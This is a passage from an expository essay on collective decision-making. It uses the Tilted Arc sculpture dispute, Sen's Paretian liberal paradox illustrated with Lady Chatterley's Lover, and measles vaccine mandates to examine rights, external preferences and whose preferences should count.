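| Ines | −$40 | Remove | $40 |
| Tomas | −$30 | Remove | $30 |
| Ruth | +$60 | Keep | $0 |
| Omar | +$50 | Keep | $0 |
| Lena | +$40 | Keep | $0 |

Ines pays $40 to keep a sculpture worth $60 to her, a gain of $20. Exaggerating gains her nothing, because any report above $40 keeps the sculpture at the same price. If she reports less than $40, the sculpture is removed and she loses her $20 gain. Ruth could get it removed by reporting −$61 or lower, but she would then owe $60 for a removal worth only $40 to her.

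The same reasoning covers everyone. Let v be a person's true value for keeping the sculpture and S the total that the others report. Once the tax is included, that person is better off by

v + S

if the sculpture stays than if it goes. (If S is negative, keeping it gives them v minus a tax of −S. If S is positive, removing it costs them a tax of S and keeping it gives them v.) They therefore want it to stay exactly when v + S is positive, and by reporting v honestly they make the rule do just that, whatever the others have said.

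The tax raises $70 here, and the organisers can't simply return it to the five, because a refund that depended on people's reports could give them a new reason to lie. If the money leaves the group, the five pay $70 for a decision that was worth $20 to them, and together they would have been better off removing the sculpture. In a large group, a single report seldom changes the result, so the tax is usually much smaller. The method also fails if people collude. If Ines and Tomas both report $200, the sculpture would stay even if either report were left out, so neither pays anything.

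Clarke's method also assumes that a dollar measures the same thing for everyone. Suppose Ruth cleans the offices where Ines is a lawyer. On a lawyer's salary, Ruth might pay $80 to be rid of the wall instead of $40. The total would then be −$20 and the sculpture would be removed, although Ruth would dislike it no more than before. Separate pizzas avoided the need to compare Ruth's feelings with Ines's, but adding up their dollar amounts requires that comparison. The method also requires people to be able to name a price, which is harder for a forest they will never visit than for a plaza they cross every day.

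### Experts, users and the artist

People at Federal Plaza argued about who was entitled to choose, and nobody tried a Clarke tax. One answer was that experts should choose. A sculpture may outlast its first critics, and people who know the history of art may be better at guessing which works later generations will value. Time's critic thought that Maya Lin's Vietnam memorial in Washington, which he found the most moving war memorial in America, owed its form to Serra's earlier work. Serra pointed out that the government didn't ask the workers what chairs they wanted, and asked why they should vote on sculpture. But 1,300 people had petitioned against the sculpture, and an office manager would probably replace a chair that drew as many objections.

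Expertise about art also doesn't help anyone judge how much open space office workers need. Diamond said he was in no position to judge the work's merit, which he left to "the art community and future generations", and Ink said he hadn't judged it either. The courts accepted these denials. They are a little hard to believe in full, since Diamond's report also said that the atmosphere of the plaza had been "turned into affrontery", which sounds like an aesthetic complaint. Still, somebody could consistently think *Tilted Arc* a masterpiece and want it moved.

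The users said that they had to live with the sculpture every day and that nobody had properly asked them first. Ink agreed that the local community had too little chance to comment when Serra submitted his models. But the people who work in a building change over the years, and a majority that gets its way on every commission may leave the minority with nothing. Time's critic predicted that a rule requiring public acceptance would produce "a perfect level of mediocrity".

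Serra based his claim on a promise he said officials had made before he signed, that the work would stay permanently. But the written contract made it the property of the United States and put no limits on what the government did with it afterwards. Time's critic thought the deal mattered most. He argued that GSA had seen the models and knew what it was buying, so it should not have held a hearing four years later to change the rules. He plainly didn't enjoy the sculpture, and wanted it to stay partly as a monument to the follies of patrons and artists.

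The courts sided with the government, which owned the sculpture. The appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech mainly protects private expression, and this work was government property. It also said GSA could have removed the work for being ugly, according to artistrights.info's *Serra v. U.S. General Services Administration*. In 1990, the year after the removal, Congress gave artists some rights over works that other people own, including the right, in certain cases, to sue an owner who destroys one.

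### A style for federal buildings

On 28 August 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order making classical and traditional architecture the preferred choice for federal courthouses, agency headquarters, federal buildings in and around Washington, and other federal buildings costing more than $50 million. Classical design is the default in the capital. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Making Federal Architecture Beautiful Again* (2025), allows other styles "in appropriate circumstances", and its definition of "traditional" includes Gothic and Pueblo Revival as well as classical styles.

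The order also changes who is supposed to decide. The New Republic's *The Non-Fascist Case for Classical Architecture* explains that federal guidelines from the 1960s had renounced any official style. Trump's order requires design to flow from the preferences of the American people to the architectural profession, "and not vice versa". Its definition of the "general public" leaves out artists, architects, engineers, critics, and anyone who teaches art or architecture, which would exclude many of the people who spoke up for *Tilted Arc*.

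The order sets up no vote, poll or hearing to find out what the public prefers, though it seems to favor users over experts. It requires the head of GSA to warn the president before approving a design outside the preferred styles. The American Institute of Architects objected that communities would have less say, according to Buildings' *Executive Order*.

Holland (2026), in *Tear your eyes away from the ballroom*, cites a 2020 Harris Poll of 2,000 Americans in which more than 70% preferred traditional designs for courthouses and federal offices, regardless of party. The National Civic Art Society, which commissioned the poll, later helped draft the order. Because the Society had an interest in the result, a second poll would be useful, though the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large majority. But like a majority vote, a poll of this kind doesn't measure how much people care.

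Having a 70% majority also doesn't mean a group should get its way every time. One courthouse can have only one front, but a government that builds ten could make seven traditional and three modern, so both groups would have some they liked. GSA's older policy of having no official style allowed such a mixture but didn't guarantee it, and according to the order, the agency often ignored local tastes. The New Republic's writer, who loves classical buildings, opposed a draft of a similar order during Trump's first term. His position was much like that of Iceland's president, who disliked pineapple on pizza but was glad he couldn't ban it, except that somebody has to choose what a courthouse looks like.

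Federal policy on architectural style has changed with the president. Trump issued an order favouring classical architecture in his first term, and Joe Biden's administration revoked it, as The Art Newspaper (2022) reported. But the buildings remain when the policy changes. In June 2026 GSA published the design of a new courthouse in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which the district's chief judge expects to stand for a century. Holland describes it as the first major new design the agency has announced since the order, and says that six current projects fall under it. The president of the National Civic Art Society expects people to love the building. Kevin Murphy, an art historian at Vanderbilt University, finds it intimidating and thinks it recalls the classicism of fascist states in the 1930s.

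Trump's own building projects in Washington, including a ballroom at the White House and a 250-foot arch, have been challenged in court. In early November 2026 a federal planning commission approved the arch by 8 votes to 4 after more than eight hours of public testimony. Within an hour a judge had halted work for two weeks to consider the legal challenges, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Tacky Arch Plans Hit With Humiliating Reversal*. By then at least nine judges had taken on cases about such projects, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Judges bristle as they are forced to decide the details* (2026). One of them, Ana Reyes, had told the parties in a golf course case that she was a judge and did "not speak for the trees". Like the judges in Serra's case, she had to rule on what officials were allowed to do, whatever she thought of the result.

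Murphy's objection to the Chattanooga courthouse is partly moral, as were some of the speeches defending *Tilted Arc*. But even if everyone agreed that square columns were purely a matter of taste, Chattanooga would still be getting one courthouse, and its residents would need some way to decide how it should look. By contrast, two residents who disagree about whether God wants people to fast during Lent can each act on their own answer, though both may think that question matters far more.

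## Lady Chatterley's Lover: wanting a say in what others read

In October 1960 Penguin Books went on trial at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, for publishing the uncut text of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's 1928 novel about a titled woman's affair with her husband's gamekeeper. Under a law passed the year before, the jury had to decide whether the book would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its readers and, if so, whether its literary or other merits justified publishing it. The prosecutor, Mervyn Griffith-Jones, asked the jurors whether it was a book "you would even wish your wife or your servants to read". The defence called 35 witnesses, including the Bishop of Woolwich, who said Christians ought to read it. After three hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found Penguin not guilty.

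Chattanooga can have only one new courthouse, but each resident of a town can decide whether to read a novel. The prosecutor and the bishop, however, both expressed external preferences, since they wanted other people to read the book or to leave it alone. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) used the novel to show that when people have preferences like these, even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle.

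### Sen's proof

There is one copy of the book and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it (x), Lewd reads it (y), or nobody does (z).

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | z: nobody reads it | x: Prude reads it | y: Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | x: Prude reads it | y: Lewd reads it | z: nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it because, in Suzumura's telling, he is afraid of how Lewd might behave afterwards. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would prefer that Prude had to read it, because he thinks it would educate Prude.

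Now let each of them decide about his own reading. The only difference between x and z is whether Prude reads, and he would rather not, so society should rank z above x. The only difference between y and z is whether Lewd reads, and he wants to, so y should rank above z. But both men prefer x to y, so by the Pareto principle x should rank above y. Writing ≻ for "ranks above",

x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x.

Whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another outcome higher. Giving the book to Prude overrides his choice not to read it, and throwing it away overrides Lewd's choice to read it. If Lewd gets the book, both would rather Prude had it.

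By Sen's theorem, no rule that chooses among the available outcomes based on everyone's rankings can meet all three of these conditions. Unrestricted domain (U) requires the rule to work whatever rankings people have. The Pareto principle (P) forbids choosing an outcome when everyone prefers another available one. Liberalism (L) requires that at least two people are each "decisive" over at least one pair of outcomes, meaning that if the person prefers one of the pair, society never chooses the other while the preferred one is available. Sen had in mind pairs that differ only in something personal, such as whether a person's bedroom walls are pink or white. L is very weak, since it could hold in a country where two people may each choose their wallpaper and nobody may choose anything else.

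To prove the theorem, suppose that Ines is decisive over one pair and Tomas over another. If the two pairs are the same, let Ines and Tomas disagree about it. Her right then rules out one of the outcomes and his rules out the other, which leaves nothing to choose. If the pairs have one outcome in common, give Ines and Tomas the rankings of Prude and Lewd, and let everyone else prefer x to y. If the pairs have nothing in common, call hers {x, y} and his {z, w}, and choose these rankings, from best to worst:

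- Ines: w, x, y, z
- Tomas: y, z, w, x
- everyone else: any ranking with w above x and y above z

Ines's right puts x above y, and Tomas's puts z above w. Everyone prefers w to x and y to z. So w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w, and again every outcome has another ranked above it. Condition U allows us to pick these rankings because it requires the rule to work for every possible set of individual rankings.

Sen concluded that anyone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle. Economists had seldom questioned the principle, and it can look like an expression of liberty because it gives people what they unanimously want.

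### Where the conflict comes from

The problem remains even if Prude and Lewd each have a copy, so that each can decide whether to read it regardless of what the other does. Suppose Prude loses 2 points if he reads the book and another 3 if Lewd reads it. Lewd gains 1 point from reading it and another 2 if Prude reads it. In the table, Prude's score comes first.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
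|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | −5, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Prude doesn't read | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other does, Prude is 2 points better off not reading and Lewd is 1 point better off reading. Free choice therefore gives Prude −3 and Lewd 1, although both would do better if Prude read the book and Lewd didn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself given what the other does, but both would prefer another possible result. Suzumura credits the economist Ben Fine with noticing the resemblance.

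Prude's 3 points and Lewd's 2 are the only parts of their scores that depend on what someone else reads. If we remove those points, free choice has the same result as before, but the scores are now 0 and 1, the highest that either can get. Free choice now works as it did for pizza. The options were already separable, and the conflict came entirely from external preferences.

One way out would be to give people a right to decide only where their choice doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. Two critics of Sen, Hillinger and Lapham, defended a principle like this. Sen (1971), in a reply also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, objected that it would protect a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects". A right to read a book matters most when somebody wants to stop you. Sen added that this kind of liberalism never conflicts with the Pareto principle because it demands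 nothing beyond what that principle already demands.

### Rights that conflict with each other

Rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle, as they did when Tomas kept copying Ines's pizza topping. Gibbard showed this in 1974 by extending Sen's condition in a natural way. If Ines may choose white walls for her bedroom when Tomas's are yellow, she should surely also be free to choose them when his are white, and Tomas should have the same right over his own walls. Each is then decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in the colour of his or her own bedroom.

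Suppose again that Ines wants to differ from Tomas and he wants to match her. There are four possible outcomes.

| Ines's walls | Tomas's walls | Who would change colour |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | Ines, to yellow |
| Yellow | White | Tomas, to yellow |
| Yellow | Yellow | Ines, to white |
| White | Yellow | Tomas, to white |

In each of the four rows, somebody prefers the outcome they could reach by repainting their own room. That person's right to choose the color of their room rules out the row, so no outcome is left for a social choice rule to pick.

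Gibbard's condition, that each person prefers one colour for their own walls whatever the other does, removes this conflict. If there were still a loop of outcomes, each ranked above the next because of somebody's right, at least one step would depend on the right of some person, say Ines. The colour of her walls would change only at the steps that depend on her right, and each of those steps would go from a colour she likes better to one she likes less, whatever the other rooms look like. Because the loop ends where it began, she would have to like her starting colour less than itself, which is impossible.

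Such preferences are unconditional, but they need not be self-regarding, and they don't prevent Sen's problem. In Gibbard's example, which Suzumura retells, two people each like one colour unconditionally and care more about the other's room than their own. Suppose Ines wants both bedrooms white and Tomas wants both yellow. Left to themselves, Ines paints her room white and Tomas paints his yellow. But both would prefer Ines's room yellow and Tomas's white, since each would then have their preferred colour in the room they care about more. If neither minded what the other did, their preferences would still be unconditional, and neither problem could arise.

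### Waiving a right or trading it

Prude and Lewd could make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. With the scores above, each gains a point. Gibbard appealed to a libertarian tradition in which a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". If both men agree freely, it is hard to say that anyone has violated their rights, even though Prude ends up reading a book he hates.

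The deal is hard to keep, however. Once Lewd has stopped reading, Prude gains 2 points by secretly stopping too, and Lewd gains 1 by secretly starting again. To prevent this, somebody would have to check what they read in private, which is roughly what a liberal wants to avoid. Deals also work badly in large groups. Griffith-Jones could hardly have bargained with everyone who might buy the Penguin edition.

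In Gibbard's formal version, a person waives a right, without any need for a deal, if using it could lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome the person likes no better than the one they were trying to avoid. Suppose Prude uses his right to avoid reading the book, which moves society from x to z. Lewd can then use his own right to move society from z to y, which Prude likes even less than x. Prude therefore waives his right, and the result is x. Gibbard proved that a rule built on such waivers always selects at least one outcome and never violates the Pareto principle.

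But under this rule, a man who would refuse on principle to bargain over his reading loses his right just as a willing trader does, because his ranking counts as a waiver. Suzumura objects to the rule's result in the second example about bedroom walls, where Ines's room is painted yellow and Tomas's white. He finds this "rather hard to swallow", since both get a colour they dislike in their own rooms.

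The result also depends on exactly when people waive their rights. In the case where Ines wants to differ and Tomas wants to match, suppose that neither otherwise cares which colours they have. If Ines switches from white to yellow, Tomas follows, and she is no better off than before. Under Gibbard's rule she waives her right, since using it could leave her with something she likes no better. The economist Jerry Kelly thought that she should waive it only if she might end up worse off. Suzumura proved that this correction, though it seems reasonable, brings the impossibility back. Neither Ines nor Tomas can end up worse off by using their rights, so neither waives them, and their rights again rule out all four outcomes.

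### Rights as limits and rights as moves

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen was wrong to treat rights as part of a ranking of whole outcomes. In Nozick's view, people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and social choice applies only to what remains. Once Nozick has chosen to live in Massachusetts or New York, for example, society may rank only the outcomes in which he lives in the state he chose. In the same way, once Prude has chosen not to read the book and Lewd has chosen to read it, society has nothing left to rank.

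This gives a clear answer about who decides, but it doesn't reconcile liberty with the Pareto principle, because Prude and Lewd would still both prefer the outcome in which Prude reads. Nozick avoids the contradiction by applying the principle only after people have exercised their rights. In effect, he puts liberty ahead of the Pareto principle, as Sen said a liberal might have to.

Nozick also held that rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise their own at once. Braham and van Hees later proved that four conditions a libertarian might want a complete system of rights to meet can't all hold together. *The Irrelevance of the Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism* argues that the proof matters only if libertarians are committed to all four.

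In 1992 Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed an idea close to Nozick's. They describe rights with a "game form", which lists the players, the moves open to each, and the outcome of each combination of moves. It does not include the players' preferences. Ines's right to choose her clothes means that she may wear any shirt she owns, and perhaps also that other people may not punish her for it.

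Their main example has a conformist and a non-conformist who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Each gets dressed without knowing what the other will wear. The conformist most fears wearing white while the other man wears blue, so he plays safe and puts on blue. The non-conformist most fears that both will wear blue, so he plays safe and puts on white. When they meet, the conformist wishes he had worn white too. If he has a right in Sen's sense to decide between both wearing white and the actual outcome, society has violated it. But it would be odd to say that he has lost a right, because nobody stopped him from wearing white and he just guessed badly.

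This also resolves Gibbard's problem about the bedrooms. Ines and Tomas each paint their own bedroom. Whatever colours they choose, one of them will be disappointed, but both have had the freedom they were entitled to.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura also point out that some rights have little to do with what their holder prefers. A government that executes a man for being a Hindu violates his rights even if he wants to be a martyr. Sen, however, had argued that people can have rights over things they don't control. A Hindu may have a right to be cremated, for example, but has to rely on others to do it. The three accept this, and allow someone else to act as the person would have chosen.

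Game forms seem to describe the freedom to read a book better than Sen's condition does. But the table of scores for Prude and Lewd is itself a game, and when both choose freely in it, they still reach a result that both like less than another. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura expect the conflict with the Pareto principle to persist under almost any plausible account of rights. They also set aside how a society decides which moves to allow, which is what the jury had to decide in 1960. Everyone in court knew which moves each side wanted to allow, and a game form could have described either answer equally well.

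### Leaving out preferences about other people

If external preferences cause the trouble, perhaps some of them should not count. The economist Julian Blau suggested a way to recognise meddlesome ones without measuring how strongly anyone feels. In the last case of Sen's proof, Ines ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z. The pair she is entitled to decide, x and y, is in the middle of her ranking, and Tomas's pair, w and z, is at the ends. So she cares more about the choice between his options than about the choice between her own. Blau counts this as meddling, and Prude and Lewd both do it too. When there are only two people, and their rights don't already conflict, Sen's problem arises only if both of them meddle.

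Blau's test doesn't distinguish good reasons for caring from bad ones. A mother who cares more about whether her adult son takes heroin than about the colour of her own walls is a meddler by this test, though few people would blame her. Her son may still have the right to decide, but the reason can't be that her concern is improper.

Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences was broader. His own example of double counting was a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes, or because they think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts their preferences, the swimmers get extra support, and the theatregoers may lose because their neighbours disapprove of them. Dworkin thought this failed to treat people as equals.

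The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice here. The swimmer and the neighbour who admires swimmers each have a preference, and a town that ignores the neighbour's fails to count the neighbour at all. Hart seems right about this. Dworkin's better argument is that the theatregoers shouldn't lose their theatre because other people look down on them, even if the town counts every preference correctly.

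The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that society should aim to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but in 1977 he argued for leaving out antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, the aim of satisfying preferences rests on goodwill towards everyone, which gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another. Whether to leave out antisocial preferences would also be a question for a CEV if some people still wanted to hurt others after thinking for longer.

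Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences would help the stray dog, but it may not help Lewd. Prude objects to the book because he sincerely believes it will do harm, not out of envy or malice, and he may be worried about Lewd as well as everyone else. Lewd thinks reading it would do Prude good. If neither preference is antisocial, both still count and the conflict remains. Harsanyi later proposed excluding all external preferences, including benevolent ones, which removes the conflict but also a great deal else.

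The main objection to excluding every external preference is that this also excludes benevolence and moral conviction. A grandfather's wish that his grandchildren should be happy is external, as is a donor's wish that strangers should have enough to eat. A defender of exclusion can reply that this loses very little, because the grandchildren's own wish to be happy and the strangers' own wish to eat still count in full. The reply works as long as those whom others care about are counted themselves. If a town counts only the preferences of its human residents, and excludes their sympathy for a neighbour's dog, nothing in the count represents the dog's interests. The town could solve this by counting those interests directly, but it would have to decide to do so, and the people who want it to are relying on a moral conviction.

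The exclusion also covers people who want others to be free. The defence witnesses at the Old Bailey thought the public should be able to buy a cheap paperback, though they didn't need one themselves. That was an external preference, just as the prosecutor's was. Excluding both means that the many people who believe in letting others choose their own books can't be counted in support of that rule, even though the exclusion seems even-handed. Prude can also object. His view of the book is a moral conviction, and anyone who tells him it doesn't count has rejected his view of what matters without answering it.

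A narrower exclusion avoids most of this. In 1976 Sen suggested that people might not want certain parts of their own rankings to count. Suzumura describes a "liberal" as someone who asks society to count only those of their preferences that fit with everyone's choices in their own protected spheres. The rights of Prude and Lewd give the order y, z, x. If Prude is a liberal in this sense, he still insists on not reading the book himself, but he withdraws his preference for x over y because it contradicts that order. The preference for x over y is then no longer unanimous, and Lewd gets the book. The result is the same if Lewd is the liberal instead. Sen and Suzumura proved that one such person is enough to avoid the contradiction, provided that the rights don't conflict.

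This still allows benevolence that doesn't affect somebody else's protected choices. The grandfather can vote for better schools, and the bishop can recommend the novel. Prude can go on disapproving of the book, just as Iceland's president could go on disliking pineapple. But this helps only if somebody is willing to hold back, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, and if people agree on what belongs in each protected sphere.

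### Disagreeing about what is private

Lewd may describe his evening as a man reading a novel in his room, while Prude may describe it as an obscene book coming into a house where children live. On Lewd's description, putting the book down would change only how he spends his time, but on Prude's it would change something for the whole household. They could both accept that each person should decide their own private matters and still disagree about whether Lewd's reading is a private matter.

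*The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (Chung 2018) adds differences in perspective to the usual theory of rights. A perspective is a way of describing the possible outcomes, and each person has one as well as a ranking of those outcomes. Chung finds that as perspectives become more diverse, it can quickly become impossible to make any choice that respects everyone's basic rights.

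In Chung and Brian Kogelmann's model in *Diversity and rights*, a person may decide between two outcomes if three conditions hold: the outcomes, as that person describes them, differ only in a matter personal to that person; the person's preference about that matter is unconditional; and nobody who describes the outcomes differently objects. The argument about Ines's walls shows that such rights never form a loop when everyone describes the outcomes the same way. Their example has four people and four outcomes, with persons 1 and 3 sharing one way of describing the outcomes and persons 2 and 4 sharing another.

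| | Ranking, best to worst | Entitled to put |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | z, w, x, y | w above x |
| Person 2 | w, x, y, z | x above y |
| Person 3 | x, y, z, w | y above z |
| Person 4 | y, z, w, x | z above w |

Exactly one person opposes the way each of these rights is exercised. Person 3, for instance, prefers x to w, but describes the two outcomes as person 1 does and so has to accept that the choice is person 1's. Persons 2 and 4 describe the outcomes differently but agree with person 1's preference. The same pattern holds for the other three rights, and together the four rights give the cycle w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w. The cycle doesn't depend on the Pareto principle, and everyone's preference about their own private matter is unconditional.

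Chung and Kogelmann also prove that no loop can form if the descriptions differ only in limited ways. They conclude that rights can probably still settle disagreements among people who see the world differently, if a society defines those rights properly.

Under their definition, however, Lewd has no right to read the book at all, because Prude objects to the evening and describes it differently. Sen complained that Hillinger and Lapham would protect a freedom only until somebody objected. Here, somebody can block a freedom by objecting and also describing it differently. If the definition dropped that condition, Lewd would keep his right, but society would then have accepted his description of the evening over Prude's.

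Some of their disagreement is about facts. Prude is afraid of what Lewd will do after reading the book, and the legal test under the 1959 law was whether a book would tend to corrupt its readers. Evidence is relevant to both questions. If the novel regularly led its readers to attack their neighbours, Lewd's reading would have an external effect, and Prude would have a much better claim to a say in it.

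## Measles vaccination: a personal choice that changes others' risk

In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that the state would try to end all its vaccine mandates, including those for schoolchildren. "Who am I to tell you what your child should put in their body?" he asked, according to CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*. This is a deference rule like the one that works for pizza, since each family decides. But there is very good evidence that vaccinating one child changes other people's chances of catching measles, whereas Prude could only guess at what Lewd might do after reading a novel.

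As of early December 2026, Florida still has all its school vaccine mandates, so children there need the measles vaccine to attend school unless they have a medical or religious exemption. Only the legislature can repeal the requirements for measles, polio and several other diseases, and no legislator filed a bill to do so in 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions*. The health department can drop four others by itself, including chickenpox and hepatitis B, and proposed doing so in August. Opponents challenged the proposal, and a hearing is due to begin on 14 December, as Sexton (2026) reported in *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two*.

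Measles has returned to the United States. *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026), an advisory from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports 6,943 confirmed cases in 2026 as of 3 December, the most in 35 years. There were 2,289 in all of 2025. About 97% of the 2026 cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose status was unknown, and 775 patients went to hospital, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). The CDC lists 12 deaths, but state health departments count at least 15, according to Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026). In November the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the measles elimination status that the country had held since 2000.

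### Two schools

Epidemiologists write R₀ for the average number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18, and Texas Border Business' *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (2026) gives PAHO's figure as up to 18. If a fraction p of the population is immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects R₀(1 − p) others. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which means

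p > 1 − 1/R₀.

The herd immunity threshold is about 92% if R₀ is 12 and about 94% if it is 18. When a larger share of people is immune, the virus rarely reaches those who aren't, which gives them some protection.

Two hypothetical schools have 1,000 pupils each, and a visitor brings measles into each one. This example uses an R₀ of 15, which puts the herd immunity threshold at about 93%, and the CDC's estimate that two doses of vaccine protect 97% of the children who get them.

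| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated pupils | 979 | 928 |
| Immune pupils | 950 | 900 |
| Pupils who can catch measles | 50 | 100 |
| Pupils infected by each early case | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Average number of pupils infected | 3 | 34 |
| Risk to each pupil who isn't immune | 6% | 34% |

In School A, the visitor infects 0.75 pupils on average, who infect about 0.56 more, and so on. The average total is 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 3 pupils. In School B, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last until few pupils are left to infect. The standard model predicts that about 42% of such outbreaks die out early by chance and that about 58 pupils catch measles in each of the others, which gives the average of 34.

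School B's vaccination rate of 92.8% is slightly higher than the national rate for kindergartners, which Parkinson says fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. In Florida, 88.9% of kindergartners had completed their required vaccinations, according to WLRN's *Florida's surgeon general wanted to repeal vaccine mandates* (2026). Averages can understate the risk in some places, because unvaccinated children often live near each other and go to the same schools.

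School B has 51 more unvaccinated pupils than School A, and 31 more pupils catch measles each time it arrives. About 17 of those extra cases are among the 51. The other 14 are among pupils who would not have been immune in either school. The vaccine hadn't worked for most of these pupils, and others may have been unable to be vaccinated.

Some of the people most at risk aren't at school. Babies can't have the vaccine before they are six months old (Owens 2026, *America's measles return leaves infants vulnerable*), and usually get their first dose at about a year. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, so doctors don't give it to pregnant women or to people with severely weakened immune systems. On 1 December Wisconsin announced the death of a baby who had caught measles before birth. Staying away from sick people isn't reliable protection either, because the virus can remain infectious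 in the air for two hours after a patient has left, according to the CDC.

Vaccination therefore has an external effect, because Ines's decision about her own child changes the risk to Ruth's, whatever Ruth thinks of it. The effect also weakens Ines's reason to vaccinate, since her child would be fairly safe unvaccinated in School A. If enough parents reason this way, School A's vaccination rate will fall to School B's.

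### Harm and offence

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use power over an adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the person's own good. On this principle, an adult may refuse the tetanus vaccine, however foolish that is, because tetanus doesn't spread from one person to another. Measles does, so society may at least consider stepping in when someone refuses that vaccine.

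Mill knew that people could claim to be harmed by conduct they merely disliked. He replied that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that they hold it, just as there is none between an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it. So Ruth's disgust at pineapple gives her no claim over Ines's lunch, and Prude's disgust gives him none over Lewd's evening. But measles makes a baby ill whatever anyone thinks of the neighbours.

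Mill also limited his principle to adults. When parents refuse a vaccine for a child, the child bears most of the risk, so the choice isn't self-regarding even if the child never meets anyone else. The claim that each family should choose therefore combines two rules, one that defers to people about what enters their own bodies and one that defers to parents about their children, and someone could accept the first but doubt the second.

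The US Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge required residents to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that an earlier vaccination had made him ill. A court fined him $5, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members, and that there could be no real liberty for all if each person could act regardless of the injury to others.

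The ruling had limits. Harlan suggested that courts could protect an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous, and the penalty for refusing was a fine, not forced vaccination. Jacobson had refused during an outbreak, but in *Zucht v. King* (1922) the Court let a Texas city keep unvaccinated children out of school when there was none. Both rulings allow states to require vaccination but don't oblige them to, so they don't prevent Florida from dropping its mandates.

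### The case for exemptions

A vaccine goes into somebody's body, which makes a mandate more intrusive than a speed limit or a tax. Most people think nobody should have to give blood to a stranger, even if the stranger will die without it. Bodily integrity can be worth protecting even when it leaves others worse off, and a right to refuse that gave way whenever this happened would be worth very little. Supporters of mandates reply that parents can refuse and teach the child at home, but a single parent with a full-time job would find that hard.

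Any one family also adds little to the risk. If one more child in School A goes unvaccinated, each early case infects 0.765 pupils on average instead of 0.75. That adds about a fifth of a case among the other pupils each time measles reaches the school, which may not happen for years. People routinely impose risks of about this size on each other without being asked to have an injection to prevent them.

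Some parents object to vaccination as a matter of conscience. A state that forces people to do what they sincerely believe is wrong damages something important to them, even if they are mistaken. If enough other pupils are vaccinated to keep the school above the herd immunity threshold, it is hard to see what would justify forcing these parents to comply.

These are good reasons to allow some exemptions, but they don't justify giving one to everybody who wants one. Each of the 51 families who account for the difference between the two schools can truthfully say that its own share is small, yet together they add 14 cases among other people's children. A rule that excuses one family because its share is small has to excuse the others too, so it makes sense to judge the rule by what happens when all of them use it.

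With an R₀ of 15, a school of 1,000 needs about 962 vaccinated pupils to reach the herd immunity threshold, leaving 38 places for unvaccinated pupils. Children who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons have the strongest claim to those places, and if one family takes one of the rest, another family can't have it. Nationally, 4.2% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine in 2025–26, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated 2026). At that rate, a school of 1,000 would have 42 exempt pupils, though not all of them would be exempt from the measles vaccine. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *new cdc data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) attributes the whole rise since 2019–20 to religious and personal exemptions.

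If too many people want an exemption, the state needs some way to choose among them. A lottery would be impartial, but it would ignore how strongly each family objects. Florida accepts religious objections but not other moral ones, so an atheist whose objection is just as sincere has a reasonable complaint. Its health department proposed adding "sincerely held moral or ethical belief" as a ground for exemption, but dropped the idea in August. A state could instead ask every objector to attend a session with a doctor, which would discourage parents who want an exemption only because the paperwork is easier than two vaccination appointments.

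### Facts and acceptable risk

Some of the dispute in Florida is about facts. At a public meeting in December 2025, campaigners repeated the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Researchers have tested it in very large groups of children. Anders Hviid and colleagues, for example, followed more than 650,000 children born in Denmark and reported in 2019 that those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not. A parent who refuses the vaccine for fear of autism is acting on a false belief, as Yudkowsky's Fred does when he asks for the wrong box.

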